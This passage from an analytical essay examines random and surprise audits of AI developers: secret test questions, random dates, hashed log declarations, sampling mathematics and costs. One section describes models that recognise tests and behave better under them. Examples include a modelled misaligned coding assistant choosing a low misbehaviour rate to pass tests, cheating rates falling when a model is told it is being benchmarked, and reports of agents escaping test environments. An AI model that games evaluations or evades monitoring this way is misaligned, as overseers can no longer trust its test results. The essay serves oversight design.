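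This rule still lets the auditor give different developers the same questions. The auditor could draw one secret test, run it on every developer's current models on the same day, and then retire it. Comparisons between developers would need no statistical adjustment, because every model would have answered the same questions. The auditor would need reference models only to compare results from different years.

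A technical solution may eventually make such rationing unnecessary. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot that Google announced in August 2026 with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and three other organisations. A secure computing environment runs the model and the test together, so Google can't see the questions and the auditor can't see the model's weights, the numbers that define how it works. If this is reliable, the developer learns almost nothing when a test is run, and the auditor can use long tests without the leakage shown in the earlier table. The pilot used a Gemini Flash Lite model rather than Google's most capable one, and the environment was part of Google's own cloud service.

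### Schemes that already draw or hide questions

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services, includes a detailed procedure for drawing test questions at random. The standard took effect on November 1, 2025, and gives the procedure in an appendix of reference methods. The appendix calls for a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from incitement to subvert state power to the disclosure of trade secrets. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others needs at least 20.

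Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a question bank for people to grade and at least 1,000 for automated grading. At least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. A second bank contains questions that the model should refuse, and a third contains questions that it should answer. Each of these two banks has at least 500 questions, and testers draw at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from the second bank and no more than 5% of those drawn from the third. All three banks need updating at least once a month.

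A random draw of 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 is large enough to make a 90% pass mark meaningful. A model that would answer 89% of the bank acceptably has only about a one-in-twelve chance of passing.

But the instructions for building the banks don't require keeping them secret from the company. A developer that has all 2,000 questions can train on them and pass whichever thousand the testers draw. The random draw means it has to prepare for 2,000 questions instead of 1,000, which is little extra work for a company that trains models on trillions of words. The monthly updates would help more, but the instructions don't specify how many questions must change.

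AILuminate, a set of safety tests from the nonprofit consortium MLCommons, keeps half of its prompts private. For each language, its main safety test has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private prompts for official testing, covering 12 categories of hazard. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as one test needed, and these were split in two. Developers can use practice results internally, but according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, they can publish only official results under the MLCommons name.

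This arrangement gives developers the fair warning that supporters of announced checks want, without revealing the official prompts. It also makes cheating easier to detect. MLCommons designed the two halves to be statistically equivalent, so a model that hasn't trained on the practice prompts should do about equally well on both. Each half has 12,000 prompts. If the same grading system found unsafe answers to 120 practice prompts (1%) and 240 official ones (2%), chance would almost never produce such a gap.

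Even hidden prompts become less useful as models improve. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) describes a system, still being built, for replacing prompts when they no longer separate safe models from unsafe ones. The system uses item response theory to decide which prompts to retire and replaces them from a reserve. After each change, it recalculates the whole set's difficulty and how well the set covers the 12 hazards, so that the new test remains comparable to the old one.

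MLCommons also cites BenchRisk, an independent framework that rates how well benchmarks resist various kinds of failure. Among 26 benchmarks, the median score for longevity was 5 out of 100, while AILuminate scored 75. These scores rate the design of each test and don't measure how much any developer has gamed it.

Other testers hide even more. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology often keeps the images from its face recognition tests secret after publishing the results, as Truong and colleagues describe in their paper on private benchmarks. Scale AI uses unpublished questions for its SEAL leaderboards and blocks models that may already have seen them through an API.

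### How to challenge a secret test

If the questions are secret, other researchers can't repeat the test or find its mistakes. A developer can't show that a question was ambiguous or that the grader marked a safe answer as dangerous. Secrecy can also hide a conflict of interest. Scale AI sells training data to some of the companies whose models it ranks, and outsiders can't check whether that data resembles the test.

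Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private and making its design public. The auditor would publish what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so, as the College Board does for the SAT, the American university admissions exam. The auditor would keep the questions, answer keys and scoring thresholds hidden. Outsiders could then criticise the method but not a particular question.

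Publishing retired questions, as exam boards do with past papers, fills much of that gap. An auditor that gives every developer the same 200 questions can then retire them and release all 200 with the models' answers, so that researchers can regrade the answers and look for errors. Developers tested over an API have already received the questions, so the release tells them little they couldn't have known, though it helps companies that weren't tested. The auditor then has to pay for 200 new questions.

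A second auditor can repeat the test with a new draw from the same question bank before the questions are retired. If a model scores 80% on 400 questions, the score has a typical error of 2 points from chance alone. Scores from two such draws should usually be within about 6 points of each other, and a larger gap would suggest a problem with one of the tests. Outsiders would still need proof that the first auditor made the original draw honestly.

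An auditor can also publish questions without losing all protection against cheating. *CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2026) proposes tests that limit how well an honest model can do. For example, each question could have two equally correct answers, with a coin toss deciding which one the secret key accepts. A model that hasn't seen the key then has an expected score of at most 50%, however capable it is. On 100 such questions, it has about a 0.2% chance of getting 65 or more right, so a score of 80 would be strong evidence that the key had leaked. The method wouldn't detect a developer that had practised on the published questions without the key.

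Some questions should never become public, such as those that would help someone make a biological weapon. Once these questions are retired, the auditor could show them to a government institute or another group with the right security clearance, which could report on their quality.

A developer whose release depends on the result can't wait a year for the auditor to retire the questions, but the auditor can show it the disputed ones immediately and retire those early. Suppose the pass mark is 90% and a model gives acceptable answers to 178 of 200 questions, or 89%. If four of its failures were grading errors on badly worded questions, and the auditor drops those questions, the score becomes 178 out of 196, or 90.8%, and the model passes. But a developer will challenge only the questions its model failed. Before changing the result, the auditor should therefore also review a random sample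 of the answers it marked as acceptable.

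## Can a check stay a surprise?

Random dates lose their value if the developer learns them. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports on its own conduct for 12 rounds. The rounds represent six years of half-yearly reports under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on large online platforms.

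Suppose the company reports the share of alarms that its staff reviewed within a day. The true share starts at 50% and drifts a little from round to round, and the company wants to overstate it by five percentage points. An auditor draws 4 of the 12 rounds at random and compares the reported share for each with the true share.

If the auditor discloses the drawn dates, the company reports honestly in those four rounds and overstates in the other eight, and the auditor never catches it. Burnat and Davidson also tried two simple rules for a company that doesn't know the dates. A company that overstated in every round got through an average of 1.3 rounds before the auditor caught it. One that guessed four dates and reported honestly on those lasted an average of 2.1 rounds. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs of the simulation.

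Much of this follows from counting. Four random audits leave eight unaudited rounds. On average, these are split equally among the five gaps before, between and after the audits, so an average of 8/5 = 1.6 rounds should pass before the first audit. The average in the 30 runs was slightly lower by chance. The company that guesses has a 1 in 495 chance of escaping, because all four guesses must be right.

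A company that overstated in fewer rounds would escape much more often. If it overstates in only one round, it escapes two times in three. Its chance of escape falls to 42% if it overstates in two rounds and 14% if it does so in four. The auditor's perfect record therefore depends on facing companies that misreport most of the time.

The simulation also has no payoffs, so the company gains nothing by overstating, loses nothing when the auditor catches it, and doesn't change its behavior afterward. The results are therefore about detection and don't show whether secret dates would deter anyone. The data are synthetic too, and Burnat and Davidson don't claim to know how often real companies behave like this.

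An auditor may plan to start with a few checks and add more if something looks wrong. In the simulation, one such auditor checks two rounds, and if it finds a gap above four points, it checks every round that follows. When the company knows the dates of the first two checks, it reports honestly on both, so the extra checks never begin.

### Thin evidence

A secret date doesn't help if the report rests on too few cases. Any figure based on a sample varies by chance, so the auditor has to tolerate some difference between the reported share and the true one. With the usual 95% margin, it accepts a gap of up to

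1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the reported share and *n* is the number of cases behind it. For a share of 50%, the margin is 0.031 with 1,000 cases and 0.098 with 100. An overstatement of 0.05 stands out in the larger sample and disappears in the smaller one.

Burnat and Davidson simulated a company that cut its reports from 1,000 cases to 100 and overstated every time. A single audit, regular audits and random audits all failed to catch the overstatement. Auditing all 12 rounds would have failed too, because the auditor would have applied the same wide margin each time.

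An auditor can close this gap by requiring a minimum sample size. In the simulation, the auditor who required 500 cases flagged the company at the first audit. The margin at 500 cases is 0.044, so a company that met the requirement could no longer hide an overstatement of 0.05. Detecting smaller overstatements requires much larger samples.

The rule also flags companies that honestly have few cases to report, such as one whose new monitor raised only 80 alarms in its first month. The auditor could then examine all 80.

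### How preparations give a visit away

The simulated auditor only has to keep a list of dates secret, but a real one also has to get into the building. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may need time to vet the auditors, issue laptops, arrange supervision and interviews, and open its systems. It may also have to pause or change a large training run. The employees who make these preparations will know that a visit is coming.

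Some notice is harmless if the problem would take longer to hide than the notice allows. Suppose a developer has let 3,000 alarms pile up unread, and each takes ten minutes to review. Clearing them takes 500 hours, or about three working days for a team of twenty. An auditor will still find most of the backlog after giving 24 hours' notice, but may find none of it after giving a week's. But if a manager has moved the reviewers to other work, he or she can move them back in an hour, so even a day's notice is enough time to hide that.

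Much of the preparation for a visit can be done well in advance. A developer could vet a pool of auditors once a year, keep their laptops and accounts active, and have a rota of staff ready to escort them. If it renews every account on the first of the month, whether or not a visit is planned, nobody can tell from the renewals that one is coming. Charnock and colleagues already want developers to agree access terms in advance so that investigators can start quickly after an incident, and the same terms would work for a spot check.

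Training runs may be less of an obstacle to surprise checks than they appear. While a model trains, the developer regularly saves copies of it, called checkpoints. Charnock and colleagues cite Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, as saying that a developer can give auditors API access to a checkpoint while training continues. An auditor could then test the model without stopping the run, but might still have to stop it to inspect the computers used for training.

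### How nuclear inspectors handle notice

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its 1972 model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, allows it to make some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. The agency must take account of the plant's operating plans. Where practicable, it also tells the country roughly when it expects to inspect, but not the day of a surprise inspection.

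Countries approve inspectors individually beforehand, so vetting doesn't delay a particular visit. The IAEA's Model Additional Protocol of 1997 also requires multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. Under the protocol, inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice before visiting a location. If they are already inspecting a site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice.

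Plants that make reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium pose a further difficulty, because material keeps arriving and leaving between visits. The IAEA deals with this through short-notice random inspections. The operator regularly files a declaration in a "mailbox", listing what it has received, made and shipped. It can't change the declaration later, and it keeps the declared items on site for an agreed time. Inspectors arrive on a random date, pick items at random and measure them to check the declaration.

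The inspections work mainly because the operator has to declare its figures before it knows whether inspectors will come or which items they will pick. By the time it hears that they are coming, it is too late to change the figures, so a few hours' notice does little harm. Every declared item also has some chance of being inspected, although the inspectors measure only a few.

### A mailbox for checkpoints and logs

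AI developers could lodge declarations in a similar way without revealing secrets. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. A developer could keep its files and send its auditor only the hashes, one for each checkpoint when it is saved and one for each day's monitoring logs at midnight. Weeks later, the auditor would pick a few files at random, ask to see them, and recompute their hashes to check that nobody had altered the files since.

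With a week's notice, the developer could still coach its staff for interviews, but it couldn't rewrite the log for March 3.

Charnock and colleagues list records that would suit such a draw, though they don't propose a mailbox. Auditors could test intermediate checkpoints for worrying tendencies that don't appear in the finished model, and read the developer's own test results from the whole training run. If those results showed a tendency to deceive rising for weeks and then suddenly dropping, auditors would want to know whether the developer had removed the tendency or only taught the model not to show it. Auditors could also sample alarms and incident logs to see how quickly staff responded.

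Random samples often miss rare problems. Suppose a developer files 2,000 alarm records, and ten of them falsely state that someone investigated the alarm. An auditor who checks 60 records at random has only a 26% chance of including at least one false record. An auditor looking for a single concealed incident would need a tip or another lead.

Lodged records reduce the need for surprise. But a hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since the developer lodged it, and the file may have been false or incomplete from the start.

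An unaltered log can also be incomplete. In its pilot at Anthropic, METR found that one monitoring system covered only traffic it attributed to Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Agent traffic with a different label went unmonitored, so even an intact log from that system would have shown nothing wrong.

Nuclear inspectors can independently check for omissions because the uranium that enters a plant must equal what leaves plus what remains. The closest counterpart in AI may be computing time. If a developer's chips ran for 10 million hours in a month and its declared training, testing and customer traffic account for 8 million, an auditor can ask about the rest. This balance is much cruder, though, and a small but dangerous experiment could easily fit within the measurement error.

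Logs of what models do may also become less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

An auditor can also run a surprise check without visiting. The auditor could trigger a harmless alarm at a random hour and time the response, as in a fire drill. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers tag auditors' test traffic so that it doesn't disrupt real work. For a drill like this, the reviewers must not be able to see the tag until they have responded.

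### Who could arrive unannounced

An auditor also needs the right to turn up. The European Commission has the broadest legal powers over frontier models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models by evaluating the models, restricting their sale in the European Union, and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

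The European Commission's powers under the EU AI Act don't amount to a spot check. Under Article 92, as adopted in 2024, the Commission can demand access to a model through an API or other technical means, including its source code. The demand must give reasons and set a deadline, so the developer learns the purpose and approximate date in advance. The Commission also has the powers of a market surveillance authority over products that a developer builds on its own model, including unannounced site visits. But Anthropic and OpenAI are headquartered in San Francisco, where European officials can't enter an office without permission.

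The Commission has reportedly taken the slower route. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. A written inquiry can compel answers about a past incident, but it gives the company time to prepare them.

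Surprise visits would otherwise depend on a contract. Illinois will require developers to hire auditing firms, so the two sides will presumably agree on dates.

A contract for spot checks would have to penalize refusal. In the earlier weekly example, a careless week gains the developer 1, and it loses 4 if an auditor catches it. Suppose it loses only 1 by turning the auditor away, perhaps through bad publicity. A careless developer will then always refuse, and it breaks even at worst, so no frequency of checks makes carelessness a net loss. The penalty for refusal should therefore be at least as large as the penalty for a bad finding. The contract could still let a developer with a real emergency postpone the visit by a few hours if it locks the relevant records immediately.

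Anyone can check a public model without warning by opening an ordinary account, much as researchers posed as shoppers to check Chile's fish markets. This takes no vetting or laptops, and the company can't easily pick out one tester among millions of users. If it did notice, it could suspend the account. Charnock and colleagues want auditors to have a legal promise that they won't be sued over good-faith testing, and that promise would need to cover suspensions as well. Undercover tests can't reach internal models or show how staff respond to an alarm.

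### A test the model recognises

Secret dates keep a company's staff from preparing, but a model needs no advance warning if it can recognise the test itself. Volkswagen's diesel cars, the standard example, contained software that detected an emissions test and temporarily switched the engine to a cleaner mode. An inspector who had chosen the car and the day by lottery would still have recorded a clean result, because the software detected the test whenever it took place. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose the difference by measuring emissions on the road.

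Volkswagen's deception was deliberate. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to introduce a different worry, that training could produce a model that behaves this way without anyone intending it. In the paper's example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 real tasks only if it passes them all. There is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it prefers to write code with security holes once it is in use.

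If a misaligned assistant misbehaved at a fixed rate of 1%, it would almost certainly fail a test. A strategic one that can't tell tests from real tasks has to pick a single rate *q* for both. It does best by maximising the chance of passing multiplied by the harm it can do afterwards, which is proportional to

(1 − *q*)^1000 × *q*.

The best *q* is 1/1,001. At that value, the assistant passes all the tests 37% of the time, and inserts about ten security holes if the company releases it. The table compares this with the case where the assistant can recognise its situation.

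| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing all tests | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned | Security holes in 10,000 real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves at a fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Can't tell tests from real tasks | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Knows for certain that 1% of real tasks are real | 100% | 50% | 100 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

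In the third row, the assistant behaves well whenever it is unsure and misbehaves only when it sees something that could never appear in a test, so it passes every test, however many the company runs. Doubling the number of tests would halve the harm in the second row, from ten security holes to five, but would change nothing in the third or fourth. Kovařík and colleagues call these models basic illustrations, and they optimistically assume that the company notices every security hole in a test.

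The same logic applies to an outside auditor. An auditor who checked more often, on secret dates, would be more likely to catch a careless company but would learn nothing new about a model that recognises every check.

### How often models recognise tests

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways, and the results aren't comparable. The simplest is to count how often a model mentions that it may be in a test, but this can badly understate how often it recognizes one. O'Brien reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time in work by the British AI Security Institute, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

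A fall in how often a model mentions being tested is hard to interpret. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised as many but mentioned them less often.

In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also had an automated judge score each transcript using readings of the model's internal states. The judge concluded in 43% of transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Without such an estimate, a reader can't tell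 whether the audit made Mythos look safer than it is, or by how much.

The trend extends to Chinese models, which rose from almost no evaluation awareness to near American levels within a few months, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. Neo Research, the Singapore laboratory behind the finding, gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60%, Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

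### What recognition does to the results

Whether a model recognises a test matters to an auditor only if recognition changes what the model does. The evidence that it does is mixed. Anthropic said in June 2026 that tests and real use appeared largely distinguishable in the internal representations of its Sonnet 5 model, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. OpenAI wrote in March that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of some alignment tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by a researcher at Apollo, described experiments in which removing a model's awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

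A small experiment suggests that the effect may have grown recently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, the comparison covers a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

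In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a broader comparison, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) examined how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, not only safer.

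Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying that a task was a test made no significant difference. Telling the model what the test was for changed its score substantially, and telling it a false purpose moved the score in the opposite direction. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring.

This may partly explain peralice's result, because the added sentence revealed the benchmark's purpose as well as its existence. If so, auditors should hide what a test measures at least as carefully as the fact that it is a test. Drawing risk areas at random and in secret hides the test's purpose from the developer, but hides it from the model only if the task doesn't make it obvious.

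### Making tests harder to recognise

Computer security has had this problem for decades. Analysts run suspicious programs in an isolated environment to see what they do, and some malicious programs behave harmlessly when they detect that environment. In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) apply the lessons to AI agents. They argue by analogy, without experiments of their own, and don't suggest that agents are malware.

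They recommend running the same task in several different environments and reporting the worst result, because an average score would hide the difference when an agent behaves well in one version and badly in another. They also propose shadow executions, in which an agent works with realistic systems while the evaluators block any action they couldn't undo. Finally, they want auditors to repeat their tests at unpredictable times after a model's release.

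Repeating a check at unpredictable times would catch a company that weakens its safeguards after passing or changes the model without saying so. But if the model recognises tests, repeating the same artificial task at a random time achieves little, so the repeat also has to resemble ordinary work.

One way to keep a check a surprise is to build it from ordinary work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that takes real conversations with a recently deployed model, removes identifying details, and uses them to simulate the deployment of a new model. Such a test contains fewer artificial clues, but it covers mainly situations that users have already produced, so a rare opportunity for sabotage may never come up.

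Another approach is to rely less on behaviour. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research gave evaluation awareness as one reason it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Opus 4.6. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators looking for deception need to see more than a model's answers. Access to the model's internal states might reveal that it has recognised a test even when it doesn't say so. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and deployment.

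The developer holds both the real conversations and the internal states, so an outside auditor needs the company's cooperation to reuse them. If the developer chooses which conversations go into the test, it can leave out the awkward ones. A mailbox would help here too. The developer would deposit the hashes of a month's conversations before the auditor drew a random sample, and the auditor would build the test from that sample.

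## What random checks cost, and how outsiders can verify them

Random dates sometimes fall close together and sometimes leave long gaps. An auditor who makes only a few checks a year can't count on the spacing evening out before a developer releases its next model, so the rule for drawing random dates matters.

### Three ways to place four checks a year

Suppose an auditor can afford an average of four checks a year at a developer, or one every 13 weeks, and can arrive on any day.

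The simplest rule is a constant hazard rate of 1/13 per week, or an average of one check every 13 weeks. The chance that *t* weeks pass without a check is then *e*^(−*t*/13), so the chance of no check in a given half-year (26 weeks) is *e*^(−2), or 13.5%. The number of checks also varies from year to year, and in 11% of years the auditor would need enough staff for seven or more.

An auditor can rule out long gaps between checks by drawing one random date in each quarter. The longest possible gap is then just under 26 weeks, from the first day of one quarter to the last day of the next. But as in the earlier example with four-week blocks, once a check has happened, no other can come until the next quarter. The time left in the quarter after a check averages 6.5 weeks, or 26 weeks a year.

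The third rule adds a quiet period, which in theory keeps the auditor from returning before there is much new to learn. No check comes in the four weeks after the last one, and from then on the hazard rate is 1/9 per week. The average wait at that rate is nine weeks, so the average gap is still 4 + 9 = 13 weeks. A gap lasts longer than 26 weeks only if no check comes in the 22 weeks after the quiet period, which has a chance of *e*^(−22/9), or 8.7%. The chance that a given half-year has no check is 9/13 of that, or about 6%. It is lower because a gap of 27 weeks, for example, covers a whole half-year only if the half-year begins in the gap's first week.

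| Schedule | Half-years without a check | Gaps longer than 26 weeks | Weeks a year known to be free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 13.5% | 13.5% | 0 |
| One random date per quarter | 0% | 0% | 26 |
| Four-week quiet period, then 1/9 per week | 6.0% | 8.7% | 16 |

The 16 weeks without checks do little harm if neglect leaves evidence that lasts more than a month. If it leaves none, the better schedule depends on the penalty. In the earlier weekly example, the constant 1/13 chance of a check deters carelessness only if the penalty exceeds about 15, and the 1/9 chance outside the quiet period does so only if it exceeds about 10. With a penalty of 20, the constant rate is clearly better because it deters carelessness all year. With a penalty of 12, the constant rate deters nothing, but the schedule with the quiet period still deters carelessness in the other 36 weeks.

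An auditor who can't accept a gap of more than 26 weeks can make that the deadline for the next check. About 9% of checks would fall on the deadline, where the developer could predict them, and the average number of checks would rise from 4 to about 4.3 a year. This problem is milder than with nursing-home inspections because the hazard rate stays at 1/9 until the deadline instead of climbing for months beforehand.

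### How many records to read

Chance also limits what an auditor finds after arriving. Suppose 1% of a developer's records have a fault, such as an alarm that nobody investigated. A randomly chosen record is sound with probability 0.99, and *n* of them are all sound with probability 0.99^*n*. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, the auditor needs

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1,

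or 299 records. Rarer faults need proportionally more. The auditor must read 2,995 records if 0.1% are faulty and 29,956 if 0.01% are. A good approximation is to divide 3 by the fault rate.

At ten minutes per record, 299 records take about 50 hours to check. The 2,995 records take about 500 hours, which is more than 12 weeks of work for one person. These sample sizes assume that the auditor recognises every fault. An auditor who notices only 80% of faults needs 373 records instead of 299.

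When the whole collection is small, the auditor can read somewhat fewer records. In the earlier example of 2,000 alarm records with ten false entries, reading 60 gave a 26% chance of finding at least one false entry, and reading about 517 raises it to 95%. But if only one entry is false, the auditor has to read 1,900 of the 2,000 for the same 95% chance.

### When suspicion beats a random sample

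An auditor who has some idea where the faults are can find one much faster. Suppose a developer has 10,000 records, of which 100 are faulty, and a screening program flags 1,000 as suspicious, including 60 of the faulty ones. The fault rate is then 6% in the flagged group and about 0.4% in the rest, so the auditor needs to check only 49 flagged records for a 95% chance of finding a fault.

A developer that knows how the screening works could keep its faulty records from being flagged. The table shows the chance of finding at least one fault by checking 299 records, first when the flags are informative and then when the developer keeps all 100 faults out of the flagged group.

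| How the auditor chooses 299 records | Flags are informative | Developer evades the flags |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 95% | 95% |
| All from the flagged group | Over 99.9% | 0% |
| 100 flagged, 199 from the rest | 99.9% | 89% |

Targeting suspicious records works better than plain random sampling when those records are worse than average and the developer can't influence which ones look suspicious. An auditor who isn't sure both conditions hold can split the sample between targeted and random checks and lose very little.

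The random part also lets the auditor estimate how common faults are. An auditor who reads only flagged records would find faults in about 6% of them and might overestimate the company's overall fault rate sixfold. With a split sample, the auditor can weight each group's fault rate by its share of all records: 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 0.44% = 1%.

### What a test costs

Testing what a model can do takes less reading and much more computing. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks once. A credible result might need eight runs, which would cost about $320,000. Averaging eight runs reduces the error from run-to-run variation by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

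Repeated runs matter because agents are inconsistent. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate could drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all of eight runs. If each run of every task had an independent 60% chance of success, the agent would succeed in all eight on only 1.7% of tasks (0.6⁸), so agents evidently handle some tasks reliably and others only some of the time.

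Methods that cut the cost of question-and-answer tests work much less well on tests of agents. Researchers have reduced one test of academic knowledge from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%, but *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that the best reduction for agent benchmarks is 2 to 3.5 times.

*EarlyEval* (2026) proposes stopping an agent's run once its outcome is predictable. One pass over a benchmark of programming tasks with images cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models, so the savings could be useful. In safety tests, however, stopping early could miss an agent that behaves well for most of a task and does something dangerous at the end.

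Auditors can also save money by testing less thoroughly, but they may then underestimate what the model can do. joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, describes machine-learning tasks that would each take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars in labour, while the agents spent at most a few dollars per attempt. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that a thorough evaluation of AI capabilities costs millions of dollars a year. The price of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, so an ability that only a well-funded auditor can afford to draw out this year may soon be within anyone's budget.

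Random content adds the cost of new questions. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, the head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, says a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on a market where governments also bid. At those prices, 20 tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million, and a developer that saw them during one check could prepare for them before the next. An auditor would have to save such tasks for areas where cheaper questions no longer reveal anything.

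### Too little time and too few auditors

Under the European Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most model evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that failed. In July 2026, some testers told Axios they were getting days instead of weeks, often through a single shared connection that limited how much they could run.

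Much of this pressure comes from release dates. An auditor who tests a model on a random date after its release has no launch deadline to meet, but the results come too late to stop the release.

Demand for auditors is rising quickly. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on December 6 that AI companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. But *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) found that too few people have the skills for a strong system of continuing oversight, such as the one proposed in Massachusetts, and that training them may take longer than many expect.

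METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

NYU Stern is more optimistic about Illinois, where the law gives auditors until 2028 to build up their staff and should encourage more people to enter the field.

The number of people needed depends heavily on how deep each check goes. Checking six developers four times a year means 24 checks a year. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack took three people six days at OpenAI's offices, or at most 18 person-days. At that rate, 24 checks would take 432 person-days, or about two full-time auditors. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about two and a half people 11 weeks, and 24 studies of that size would need about 15 full-time auditors. Neither estimate includes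 the time to build tests or train new staff.

Random timing creates a further staffing problem, because a single team couldn't carry out more than one check in the same week. If the auditor draws dates for the six developers independently, each with a 1/13 chance per week, two or more checks will fall in the same week almost four times a year on average.

The auditor can avoid having to send its team to two places at once by holding a single weekly draw for all six developers. Each developer still has a 1/13 chance of being picked each week, and there is a 7/13 chance that the team visits no one and works on its tests instead. The drawback is that a developer that hears auditors are at a competitor knows it won't be checked that week.

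### Dice in public

If an auditor makes its random draw in secret, it could skip an awkward visit or single out a company it dislikes and blame chance, and outsiders would have no way to check. Election officials face similar suspicions when they choose which ballots to recount by hand, and they have responded by making the draw in public.

In November 2025, Colorado officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice at a public meeting (Colorado Department of State, *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election*, 2025). The 20 digits formed a seed, the starting number a program uses to generate a long sequence of random-looking numbers, which determined which ballots each county had to examine. The same seed always produces the same sequence, and the state published both the seed and the program's code, so anyone could repeat the selection.

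Georgia used 20 dice to start audits in 20 counties in November 2026, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026). In Orange County, California, members of the public help roll the dice that set the random seed. The county Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* explains that observers can reproduce the sample from that seed and the ballot manifest, the list of all ballots.

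One seed can determine any number of choices. *A “Sum of Square Roots” (SSR) Pseudorandom Sampling Method For Election Audits* (Rivest, 2008) proposed a formula that combines a 15-digit seed with a voting precinct's number to give a result between 0 and 1. For a 5% audit, officials check each precinct whose result is 0.05 or less.

Some researchers wanted officials to rely on dice alone instead of programs that generate pseudorandom numbers. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, by Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, argues for programs built on cryptography. Using dice to choose hundreds of records is tedious, so a practical compromise is for the auditor to roll dice for a short seed and have software use it to select the records.

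An AI auditor could copy this method directly to choose records. Once the developer has submitted a complete list of its logs, the auditor can roll the dice in front of the developer's staff. The draw doesn't have to be secret, because the developer can no longer change the list. If the developer knew the seed before submitting the list, it could place its faulty records where the program wouldn't pick them.

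### Sealing the seed

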